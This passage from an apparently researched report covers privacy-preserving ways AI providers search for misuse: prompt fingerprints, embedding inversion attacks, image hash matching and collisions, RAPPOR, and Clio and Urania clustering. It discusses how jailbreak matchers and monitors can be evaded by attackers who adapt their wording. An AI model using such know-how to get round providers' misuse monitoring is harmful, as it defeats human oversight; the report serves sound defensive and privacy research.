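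This experiment is narrower than a real investigation because every log contained the paraphrase. A real service that receives a fingerprint doesn't know whether the attack ever reached it, and a ranking puts some entry first either way. The service therefore has to decide how close an entry must be to count as a match, and the experiment doesn't show how many harmless prompts would pass.

Gill and colleagues base their cost estimate on 100 million prompts a day across ten services, or 300 million in each service's log over 30 days. At the earlier false match rate of 8%, each search would return roughly 24 million unrelated prompts. A much stricter cut-off would return fewer but miss more of the paraphrases. An auditor needs to know how many more, and nobody has published that figure for a log of this size.

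Speed is the design's clearest advantage. Checking 968 attacks against 100,000 prompts took 0.38 seconds with fingerprints and 14.52 seconds with ordinary embeddings, a 38-fold difference. If the time grows in proportion to the log, searching a month of 300 million fingerprints for one attack would take about a second. Those fingerprints would fill 111 gigabytes, which fits in a server's memory. They take up 64 times less space than embeddings stored as 64-bit numbers, or 32 times less than embeddings stored at the more usual 32 bits.

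These storage figures imply that each fingerprint in the large test had 3,072 bits, four times as many as in the paraphrase tests. Longer fingerprints from a stronger embedding model probably help the search, but they also give an attacker four times as many noisy bits to work with at the same α.

Isak and Gill (2026) presented the system to security practitioners in *Developing & Deploying AI Fingerprints for Advanced Threat Detection*, but the published results all come from public datasets because, according to the paper, access to company data is restricted. The tests therefore leave out the shared details about tools and regions, which no public dataset contains. Those details might reduce false matches considerably, since two similar prompts are more likely to belong to one campaign if both made the model open an email tool.

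### A privacy claim without a reconstruction test

Gill and colleagues aim to ensure that nobody can rebuild a prompt from its fingerprint, even someone who knows the embedding model, the method and the noise setting. They argue that keeping only the signs discards most of the information, and that the noise makes rebuilding the text practically impossible. They did not test this. Their discussion acknowledges that the evaluation "does not assess resistance to reconstruction attacks" and treats the question as separate from the paper's focus.

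For 500 prompts, the privacy experiment compared the number of bits the noise changed with the number given by the formula. The two agreed closely, which confirms that the software flips as many bits as it should. The paper treats any remaining difference between the true and noisy fingerprints as a sign that privacy is intact. But at α = 3, about 95% of the bits are still correct, and the experiment didn't test whether those are enough to rebuild the text.

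Attacks on embeddings give some reason to think that fingerprints could be reversed. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing, from the unprotected embeddings of a smaller OpenAI model. Rounding the numbers in an embedding cut recovery sharply in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), though an attacker who trained a model on rounded embeddings might get some of the detail back. BinaryShield discards far more information than rounding does, so it should be harder to reverse, but how much harder is an open question.

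Checking a guessed prompt against a fingerprint is easier than reconstructing the prompt. BinaryShield has no secret key, so anyone who obtains a fingerprint and knows the method can do this. At α = 2, someone choosing between two candidates whose fingerprints differ in only five positions would be right about 99% of the time. The formal privacy guarantee is correspondingly weak. The privacy parameter totals 1,536 over 768 bits and 6,144 over 3,072 bits, compared with 4.4 for RAPPOR's browser reports.

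The extra details could also identify someone. If only one customer in a small country uses a particular tool, the tool and region together identify that customer, even if nobody decodes the fingerprint. Gill and colleagues regard the tools and region as free of sensitive information, which is probably true of most requests.

### Searching a provider's past outputs

BinaryShield compares prompts, but investigators often start from something a model wrote, such as a phishing email or a fake news story. An older proposal suits that case. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) suggests that the provider store every output and compare a suspect text with all of them, to identify AI-written text even after someone has rewritten it. If the closest match scores above a threshold, the text probably came from that provider's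 model.

They compared texts in two ways. BM25, a standard search-engine method, counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. P-SP compares embeddings. They set the threshold so that 1% of human-written texts would match something in the database, and tested answers of about 300 tokens. Both methods found every unaltered text. With 9,000 outputs from three models in the database, BM25 found 94% to 96% of the most heavily paraphrased answers, and P-SP found 75% to 85%.

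The better method therefore needs an index of the words, which is close to keeping the text. Only the embeddings could serve as a digest, and they missed more matches. BinaryShield's result was the reverse, with matching by meaning working better than matching by wording. The results probably differ because Krishna and colleagues compared long passages that kept many of their rarer words. Embedding models have also improved since 2023, so the gap may be smaller today.

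The method held up reasonably well on larger databases. As the number of stored texts grew from 1 million to 15 million, BM25's detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% on text in the style of Project Gutenberg books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% on Wikipedia-style text. A 1% chance of any false match among 15 million texts works out to less than one false match per billion comparisons, so long texts and a strict threshold can bring the false-match rate far below 8 in every 100.

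Short texts are much harder to match, however. When the researchers cut the suspect texts to 20 tokens, about 15 words, BM25 found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrased ones. Detection stopped improving at around 50 tokens. Many chatbot requests are shorter than that, whereas jailbreaks tend to be long, so BinaryShield may also perform worse on everyday prompts.

A match does not prove that the model wrote a text. Models sometimes repeat famous passages such as the Gettysburg Address, and these would match even though a person wrote them. A letter the model had proofread would match too. An investigator would have to read the conversation to tell a proofread letter from a generated one.

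Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing ChatGPT's outputs would take about 5 terabytes a month at its 2023 volume, which was affordable. The obstacle was privacy, because anyone allowed to query the database could test whether a particular text had passed through the service, and perhaps learn something about another user. They suggested limiting access to trusted people such as teachers, giving only yes-or-no answers, and capping the number of queries. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) adds that data protection law may limit what a company can store, and that parties to a court case might ask for access to the database.

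OpenAI has used a related approach for video and sound. According to *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the company had internal search tools that could trace videos back to Sora, its video generator, with high accuracy. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026.

### Linking attackers, not just prompts

A reworded copy of a known attack is fairly easy to match. But if an attacker sends fifty different requests over a month, there are no copies to match, so an investigator has to recognise the attacker's habits.

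*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) tested something close to this. The system sends suspicious requests to a decoy model, records the session, and builds a profile of the attacker's tactics, aims and timing, together with embeddings of the requests. In one experiment, attackers returned under new identities, and the software had to match each request to one of 30 earlier campaigns. It ranked the right campaign first 56.7% of the time and in the top five 80.7% of the time. Random guessing would score about 3% and 17%.

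A shortlist of five is useful to someone who can then read the sessions. The fingerprints did badly as an automatic test of whether two requests belong together. Precision was 0.102 and recall was 0.289, so about nine out of ten links were wrong and the test missed about seven out of ten real ones. HoneyRoute had full recordings and added no noise, so a private version would probably do worse.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, points out that comparing prompts with a store of known attacks cannot catch an attack that resembles none of them. The paper describes a shared feed of attack signatures, each digitally signed so that recipients can check who issued it. Without that check, a forged entry could make many services flag innocent users. Attackers may also adapt. Munirathinam tested one of his own matchers, which aligns a prompt with known attacks word by word and allows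 for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of 20 once the attacker knew how it scored words.

That is a small test of a different method, and Jin's detector held up much better. When an attacker could see its scores and rephrase accordingly, only 1 of 40 attacks scored below the detection threshold. But Jin's detector judges whether a request looks malicious and does not match it with earlier requests. BinaryShield has not been tested against either kind of attacker. GPT-4o wrote its test paraphrases, and they were not designed to change the fingerprint.

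## Recovering text from embeddings and fingerprints

An embedding can match a reworded prompt because it preserves much of the prompt's meaning. It often preserves enough for someone to reconstruct the prompt, a process called embedding inversion. A provider that deleted its conversations but kept their embeddings might therefore still hold much of the text in recoverable form.

### How a model turns numbers back into text

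An embedding model can't be run backwards, so an attacker trains a second model to predict texts from their embeddings. Anyone who can use the embedding model can do this by embedding millions of texts and training on the pairs. The first prediction is usually only roughly right. The attacker embeds that guess and compares the result with the target embedding, and another trained model uses the difference to correct the wording. The attacker repeats this until the two embeddings match. Two different texts almost never get the same embedding, so an exact match confirms that the guess is correct.

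Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. In one example, they tried to recover a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had his name right but gave his birthplace as Erlangen and his birth date as 11 August 1974. After three corrections, the recovered text matched the original exactly.

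The attack was trained on five million Wikipedia passages and tested on passages of 32 tokens, or about 24 words. It recovered 92% of them exactly from GTR-base, an open embedding model. This required 50 rounds of correction and a wide search through alternative guesses, without which the figure was 41%. Against an OpenAI model, the full attack recovered 61% of passages of the same length. Training took at most about two days on four GPUs, and embedding five million documents cost only $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

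Elaasar and Lopes attacked a newer OpenAI model and recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions of 60 to 80 characters. For a model from the French company Mistral, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%. These rates are well below 92%, but the attack used only five rounds of correction and no wide search. Under the same conditions, it recovered 11.1% of the general instructions from GTR-base, so the newer commercial models leaked more than the older one. The health questions may have been easier to recover because many begin the same way, for example by asking about the symptoms of a disease. Short pieces of program code were the hardest to recover.

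### Longer texts

An embedding has the same number of entries whether the text is ten words or a thousand, so it can hold less detail about each word of a long text. When Morris and colleagues went from texts of 32 tokens to texts of about 81, the share they recovered exactly from the OpenAI model's embeddings fell from 61% to 8%. Their reconstructions of the longer texts still had most of the right words, with an overlap score of 0.84 out of 1. On texts of about 128 tokens from subjects outside the training data, the overlap was between 0.52 and 0.65.

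They did not test anything longer, and a 400-word prompt has roughly 530 tokens. The published methods probably can't recover a prompt of that length word for word from a single embedding, although an attacker might still learn what it was about. This protection also depends on the provider embedding each prompt whole. To find a malicious instruction inside a long web page, a provider would probably have to embed the page in pieces, and each piece might then be short enough to invert.

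### Attacks that need fewer examples

Someone who steals a log may not have millions of texts paired with their embeddings. The attack in *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) works with 1,000 pairs. The attacker first trains a text generator on public documents, using their own embedding model. They use the leaked pairs only to calculate, in a single step, a conversion from the victim's embeddings to those of the attacker's model.

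Chen and colleagues scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words two texts share in the same order. The attack scored about 41 against two OpenAI models, compared with 54 when the generator worked on the attacker's own embeddings. The 2023 method scored below 20 with the same 1,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues report partial success with a single leaked pair, but the score of about 10 is little better than the 7 they got from random numbers. The attack also works across languages. It recovered a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon as the English "a chemical compound composed of carbon".

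Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, removed the need to train anything for a particular embedding model. A language model proposes a text word by word, and the software keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the target. This took about 90 seconds per passage on one graphics processor. The reconstructions are rough. An email from the energy company Enron congratulating someone on a promotion to MD came back garbled, but still mentioned the promotion and the title. GPT-4 judged that over 80% of the reconstructed Enron emails leaked information, though revealing anything at all about the original counted as a leak.

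*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) avoids querying the embedding model by using a stand-in trained to imitate it, which Chen and colleagues say took about 8,000 leaked samples. Zero2Text (2026) needs no leaked pairs of text and embeddings but has to query the real model. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), which compares the published attacks, all of them need either leaked pairs or queries to the model.

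### What noise hides

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to each entry of the embedding. Morris and colleagues found a level of noise that reduced search quality by only about 2%. The same noise cut their attack's BLEU score, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share, to 13% of its original value. Their attack was trained only on clean embeddings, and they warned that one trained on noisy embeddings might do better.

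Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. It learns to remove some of the noise, then reconstructs the text. The attacker doesn't need a clean embedding and can measure the noise level by embedding the same text about ten times. The table gives BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for GTR-base at the noise level that defeated the 2023 attack.

| Attack | Noise in the target | BLEU |
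|---|---|---|
| 2023 method | None | 0.63 |
| 2023 method, trained on clean embeddings | Yes | 0.13 |
| 2023 method, trained on noisy embeddings | Yes | 0.19 |
| Noise removal first | Yes | 0.49 |

On a set of toxic prompts, which are probably closer to what an abuse log contains, the new attack scored 0.72, while the 2023 method scored 0.81 without noise. Noise that barely affects search therefore gives little protection against an attacker who expects it.

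Heavier noise protects the text but also damages the embeddings. When Chen and colleagues added five times as much noise to embeddings from an OpenAI model, their attack's score fell from 38 to 21, compared with 12 for random numbers. The accuracy of a classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another fell from 74.5% to 49.5%, compared with 40.5% for random numbers.

Chen and colleagues also tried two forms of noise designed to satisfy differential privacy. The attack then scored between 11 and 13, about the same as with random numbers, while the classifier did almost as well as before at the weakest privacy setting. The noise therefore seems to have stopped this attack. They count the defence as a failure because the attack kept more than a quarter of its original score, but random numbers score about a third of the original. The defence has not been tested against an attack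 that removes noise first, and a classifier's accuracy on one task is weak evidence that an auditor could find a reworded prompt in a large log.

### Rounding to one bit

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* found that rounding each number in an embedding to 8 bits reduced text recovery. BinaryShield keeps only one bit per number, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether text can be recovered from its fingerprints.

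Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*, which presents a way to search a company's documents without showing the company the query. They trained a model to produce 256-bit codes and measured what an attacker could learn from the codes with and without noise. By calculation, the noise in the table's last row flips at least 10% of the bits, close to the 12% that BinaryShield flips at its main setting. BinaryShield's fingerprints are three to twelve times as long, so they may reveal more.

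| What the attacker has | Close reconstructions | Word overlap | Topic | Sentiment | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 92% | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 256-bit code | 59% | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 256-bit code with noise | 25% | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

The first column gives the share of 100 web passages for which an attack like Zhang and colleagues' produced a text very close in meaning to the original. The second comes from a different attack on chat messages. The last three give F1 scores for software that guessed the subject of a news story, whether a film review was positive, and which of 50 people wrote a newsgroup post. Random guessing would score about 0.02 for the author.

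Rounding and noise together removed more than half of the word overlap but hardly changed the topic score. With much stronger noise, the topic score fell to 0.50 and the author score to chance. Hua and colleagues don't try to hide the topic, because their system has to return different documents for queries on different topics.

They also measured the effect on search. Keeping only the sign of each number in an ordinary embedding, as BinaryShield does before adding noise, reduced search quality from 0.462 to 0.434 on a scale of 0 to 1, even with software re-ranking the best 500 candidates using exact embeddings. An auditor who kept only the codes couldn't do this re-ranking. In one example with noise, the codes closest to a query about who made the poppies at the Tower of London belonged to passages about Downing Street, Anzac Day and the Eiffel Tower. The passage with the answer ranked 1,439th,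 and re-ranking moved it up to fifth.

Search quality falls steeply as the privacy guarantee gets stronger. Hua and colleagues also tried randomised response, the kind of noise BinaryShield uses, with a privacy limit of 16 for the whole code. It flipped 46% of the bits and left about 6% of the search quality. In Gill and colleagues' tests of BinaryShield on a log of 50,000 prompts, the search ranked the right entry first about 80% of the time at their main setting, but only 44% of the time when they halved the privacy parameter.

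### Names and other personal details

A reconstruction can contain errors and still reveal whom the text is about. Morris and colleagues tested this on short extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. They recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly, but 89% of the full names. They also recovered general words such as "arrived" more reliably than specialised medical terms.

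A weaker attacker recovers fewer names. With 1,000 leaked pairs, Chen and colleagues scored 0.22 out of 1 for recovering names, dates and numbers from OpenAI embeddings. They scored 0.34 for organisations and 0.16 for countries and cities.

Removing personal details before computing the embedding should help more than adding noise here, because an attacker can't recover a name that was never encoded. At most, the attacker's model might guess a plausible one. But Gill and colleagues warn that their software may miss some details, and they count only the details it removed, mostly people's names, from a collection of attack prompts. Redaction also leaves the subject in place, so a prompt about a rare illness in a small town could still identify the patient. None of these studies measures how much redaction reduces recovery.

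### Who could carry out these attacks

The provider's own staff are best placed to recover text from embeddings. They have the embedding model, know how much noise the software adds, and can embed any number of sample texts. Wang and colleagues' attacker had to learn to remove noise without seeing clean embeddings, whereas an employee could produce clean and noisy versions of any text and train on both. For short prompts stored as full embeddings, an employee could probably read a large share of what the company had told customers it deleted. The company would have to control access to the embeddings about as strictly as access to the conversations themselves.

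An outside thief has almost the same advantage if the provider uses a public embedding model. A private model makes the attack harder, but a few thousand leaked pairs of texts and embeddings can make up for not having access to it. Secretly scrambling the order of an embedding's numbers helps even less. When Chen and colleagues did this to OpenAI embeddings, the attack's score fell only from 38 to 34, because an attacker can learn both the conversion and the scrambling from the same 1,000 pairs. A thief who was also a customer might already have such pairs from their own prompts.

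A court or agency that obtained the log might be able to list the accounts that had asked about abortion, say, or a particular protest without reconstructing any text, by training a classifier on sample texts. This wouldn't work on exact hashes. Hua and colleagues' topic scores suggest that it would work on one-bit codes even with moderate noise, although they tested only broad news categories and narrower subjects may be harder to detect. An auditor looking for phishing requests relies on the same information about subject matter, so noise strong enough to stop the agency would probably stop the auditor too.

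## Deployed systems that match hashes or report only totals

Technology companies already check users' content without having staff read all of it. They compare hashes of users' files with hashes of previously identified material, and they collect aggregate statistics that hide what any one person did. Companies have applied both methods to millions of people, whereas the evidence on fingerprints and embeddings comes mostly from experiments.

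### Finding copies of known images

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of child sexual abuse images. It is a perceptual hash, which reduces each image to a code of 1,152 bits and gives similar codes to images that look alike. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) uses it to code images already identified as illegal. An online service can then compare the code of each upload with NCMEC's list of codes and treat any pair closer than a chosen distance as a match, without holding the illegal images itself. More than 150 organisations used PhotoDNA by 2023, according to the European Commission.

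In 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had set a target for such a tool of wrongly flagging no more than one image in 50 billion and catching at least 99% of the illegal ones. The Commission later gave one in 50 billion as PhotoDNA's estimated error rate. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced the figure to a 2019 report by Farid in which he doesn't explain how he arrived at it. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) notes that users of the tool did most of the evaluations and never published them. He cites an NCMEC claim of less than one false match in a trillion and under 2% of copies missed, but advises caution because the claim lacks details.

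Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran a leaked copy of PhotoDNA on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, at least 4,629 of which were duplicates or near-duplicates. At a strict setting, it wrongly matched one pair of different pictures and missed 24.1% of the duplicates, while a looser setting produced 32 wrong matches and missed 17.8%.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is many orders of magnitude above one in 50 billion. Much of that gap may exist because the two figures measure different things. Comparing every photograph with every other makes about 20.5 billion pairs, so one wrong pair is an error rate of about one in 20 billion comparisons. That is fairly close to the official figure, if Farid also counted comparisons. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel instead count the share of photographs that match at least one wrong picture, which grows with the size of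 the collection. They estimate this share at 0.005%, or one photograph in 20,000, for a collection of a million faces at the strict setting. At that rate, a service that checked a billion innocent portraits against a list of that size would wrongly flag about 50,000.

Portraits are a hard case because they resemble one another more than most pictures do. The same researchers found no false matches in a collection of photographs without people. They could not test real abuse images because nobody with access to them had agreed to help.

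Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024. If that is the share of its flags that it later reversed, it can't be compared with the figures above, which concern innocent images. Whatever the rate measures, a person can look at a flagged picture and see whether it is illegal. OpenAI keeps suspected child-abuse images for the same purpose, as an exception to zero data retention. An auditor who had kept only the code could not make that check. Even with human review, some people have suffered severe consequences from false flags.

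### What an image hash reveals

In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) recovered the rough shapes of images from PhotoDNA codes, although PhotoDNA's designer had claimed that nobody could turn the codes back into pictures. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes software trained to produce approximate images from the codes of PhotoDNA and two newer functions, Facebook's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash. Other researchers have sorted pictures into categories using only NeuralHash codes, with a success rate of up to 52% in some categories.

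Like an embedding, a code that can match similar items has to carry information about them. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel suggest longer codes to reduce false matches, but warn that these would also reveal more.

People can also manipulate the matching. Deryck and colleagues altered harmless pictures so that their codes matched a chosen target, and slightly altered other pictures so that their codes no longer matched the originals. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), which tests the same three functions, argues that companies often deploy these functions hastily, without enough security testing.

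### Terrorist content and malware

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a shared list of hashes for terrorist images and videos. When one member identifies a propaganda video, it can add the hash, and the others can look for copies without exchanging the video. Each company applies its own rules to whatever it finds. Members have to compute the hashes in the same way. In 2019, Facebook published PDQ, a hash function for images, along with a similar function for video. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, used a tool based on PhotoDNA to find extremist videos on YouTube in 2018.

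Terrorist content is harder to judge from a hash match than child-abuse images, which are illegal whoever holds them. A clip of an attack has the same hash in a recruitment channel and in a news report, so a match identifies the clip but not the uploader's purpose. Similarly, a match on a pasted attack prompt doesn't establish why the user pasted it.

Antivirus companies exchange exact hashes of malicious files. Because changing one byte of a file changes its hash, they also use signatures, which are stretches of code typical of a family of malware. A signature can match a modified file as long as that stretch is unchanged.

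These lists contain only items that somebody has already found, so they won't include an image that a model has just generated or a phishing email it has just written for one victim. Hash lists therefore suit an AI provider better for checking what users upload than for checking what its models produce.

### Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

In 2021 Apple proposed to look for known abuse images on its customers' devices. When a customer uploaded a photo to iCloud, the phone would compute the photo's 96-bit NeuralHash and compare it with a list supplied by NCMEC and similar organisations. Encryption would stop Apple from opening the matching photos until an account had reached a set number of matches, which its engineers put at around 30. Staff would then look at those photos and could report the customer. Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging an account was less than one in a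 trillion per year.

Requiring many matches can make up for a weak hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that an ordinary portrait has a 0.06% chance of falsely matching something in a collection of a million faces. Someone who uploaded 10,000 portraits would then have about six false matches on average. If false matches were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be about one in 400 billion, or about one in 110,000 with 20,000 portraits. But they would not be independent, because a parent may have hundreds of similar photographs of one child, and if one matches by chance, others probably will too.

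Within weeks, researchers had made pairs of different pictures with the same NeuralHash, so someone could try to incriminate a person by sending them innocent-looking images. Roboflow's *NeuralHash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs that matched by accident in ImageNet, a standard research collection. It also noted that outsiders couldn't inspect the list of hashes or easily verify that nobody had misused it. Security experts warned that governments could extend on-device scanning to political dissent, or use it to identify whistleblowers and journalists.

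That last objection also applies to a provider searching a log of encoded prompts. Users can't tell from a hash whether it stands for a request to write ransomware or a paragraph of a leaked government memo, so they would have to trust whoever chose what to search for.

Apple withdrew the plan, but NeuralHash is still on its devices, and the company has not disclosed what the software now does. In Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's test, NeuralHash gave different codes to 64.7% of the duplicate portraits. Apple's design also allowed near matches, which would have caught more duplicates but produced more false matches. Apple reproduced all the researchers' results.

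### Counting home pages in Chrome

Malicious software often changes people's browser settings, and Google built RAPPOR to find out which home pages were spreading this way without learning any individual's home page. No list of known items could answer that question. Google collected reports each day from about 14 million Chrome users who had agreed to send usage statistics.

The browser hashed the home page's address to two positions in a 128-bit Bloom filter and applied the reusable noise described earlier. It then added fresh noise to each report, which made it harder to track a user by an unchanging code. Google also divided users into 32 groups with different hash functions, so that two addresses sharing positions in one group would rarely share them in the others. Its software counted how often each bit was on in each group, corrected the counts for the noise, and found which addresses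 from a list of candidates best explained them.

The analysis detected fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidate addresses, but these accounted for about 85% of home pages. The detected addresses included 31 domains that Google had not expected. The analysis could detect an address only if it was the home page of at least about 14,000 users, or 0.1% of the total. It could also find only addresses on the candidate list, a limit that *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) tries to remove.

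Rarer values take far more reports to detect, about 100 times as many for each tenfold drop in frequency. For a simpler version of the system, *RAPPOR* estimates that detecting a value held by 1% of people takes a million reports, 0.1% takes 100 million, and 0.01% takes 10 billion. The earlier example of ten offending accounts in a million is 0.001% of accounts, so detecting them would take about a trillion reports.

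Even when a value is common enough to detect, the reports barely show who has it. At Chrome's settings, a bit that was truly on was reported as a 1 about 66% of the time, and a bit that was truly off about 59% of the time. If one user in a thousand has a malicious home page, and a user's report has a 1 for both of that page's bits, the chance that this user has the page rises from 0.1% to only 0.12%. Collecting enough reports from that user to average out the fresh noise could raise it to about 0.28%. In a trial on 10,133 Windows computers, RAPPOR detected a malicious program called BADAPPLE.COM and estimated its frequency at 2.6%, but an investigator could not have used the reports to find the infected machines.

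### Clio's summaries of conversations

RAPPOR works because many people share the same home page. But few people write the same prompt, so a company that wants totals for conversations has to group them by meaning first. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this with a system it now calls Anthropic Insights.

In Clio, an AI model briefly summarizes each conversation, for example by stating the task the user asked for, and is told to leave out private details. Clio uses embeddings to group similar summaries into clusters, and another model writes a title and description for each cluster from a sample of its summaries. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information. The analyst sees only descriptions and counts. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

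To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A privacy check on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found more leakage under deliberate attack. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats plus an invented medical one. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the data, and saw only the cluster descriptions. With Claude models running the system, the attacker identified the disease in 39 of 100 tests, compared with 22 when guessing from the known facts alone. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the attack could still name the disease in 2% of cases, and it was right in all of them. Across the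 four model families they tested, the auditing model flagged none of the 163 descriptions that gave away a disease.

Anthropic thinks such an attack would take far more effort than the reward justifies, because the company samples conversations at random from a very large volume and publishes the sampling period only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance. In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that they identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The specialists worked only from published data, so their result doesn't settle the dispute about planted conversations.

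For a provider thinking of storing summaries instead of conversations, the attack results matter less than what the summaries reveal without an attack. Short summaries written by a small Claude model named the disease in 49 of the 100 medical chats, even though the model was instructed to leave out identifying information. The main subject of a medical question is often a disease. An investigator could use a log of such summaries more easily than a log of hashes, but a thief could also read it more easily.

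Summaries can also be wrong. Three outside research groups used the system in 2026 to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) says that poorly worded questions put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic withdrew all the answers to one question because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions. In its guidance, Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. An abuse log built on such questions would contain many accusations that nobody could check.

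### What formal privacy cost Urania

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) does similar work with differential privacy. It adds noise when it places the centres of the clusters and when it counts the conversations in each, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Another model writes the description from those keywords alone, so it never sees any names or malicious instructions in the conversations.

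Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and measured how many topics found by a version without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's descriptions. The table shows the sum of the privacy limits for the separate steps, and a lower sum means stronger protection.

| Total privacy limit (ε) | Topics preserved |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
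| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the loosest and strictest private settings. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappeared, but small ones are the most likely, since noise hides small clusters more easily than large ones. Most abuse is rare, so losing them would probably seriously hinder an investigator.

An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the other set in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because common keywords make summaries tidier. This is weak evidence of quality, because both sets averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when the judge scored them separately.

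The evidence on privacy is somewhat better. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports a test that tried to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data. The test scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the unprotected version, where 0.5 is guessing, so it was too weak to threaten either. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues gives a clearer comparison. With Claude models, its confident answers were always right against Clio, but only 65% were right against Urania at a limit of 50 and 48% at a limit of 25. Both limits are looser than any in the table.

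Urania's privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, so someone with hundreds of conversations on one subject gets much less protection than someone with a single one. This helps auditors, because an account that sends thousands of similar requests can form a visible cluster by itself. A guarantee covering all of a user's conversations, which Liu and colleagues leave to future research, would hide that account.

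Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests for Nano Banana, the company's image generator. Researchers are working on successors, such as *SHIP* (2026), which uses Urania as a baseline.

### Finding the accounts behind a pattern

Anthropic has caught abusers with Clio, but only by turning off much of its privacy protection. In safety investigations, Clio keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and lets authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises insights without ever analysing "any specific individual or customer's behavior", which can be true only when Clio is used for research and statistics.

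Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but staff examined the accounts, concluded that one operation was running them, and removed them. Clio also found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and a few whose heavy traffic suggested they were reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues say that several of these efforts used formats that simple text matching would have missed.

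In each case, staff used the cluster only to decide where to look. They then investigated the accounts, and a few authorised employees could read flagged conversations. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters, partly because they may include innocent users. It excludes some accounts from the analysis, including those with zero-retention agreements.

Anthropic also used clusters to check its automated filters. Clio grouped conversations and compared how often the filters flagged each group with how worrying a Claude model judged the group to be. The filters flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes and often missed translations of explicit material. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A provider could make such comparisons from summaries and filter scores without showing analysts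 who wrote what.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. One request for help with a weapon doesn't form a cluster, and if it's in the person's own words, it won't match a list of known prompts.

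## How OpenAI and Anthropic monitor misuse under zero retention

Clio excludes accounts with zero-retention agreements, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a way to look for misuse in those customers' traffic.

### From the 30-day rule to customer-held logs

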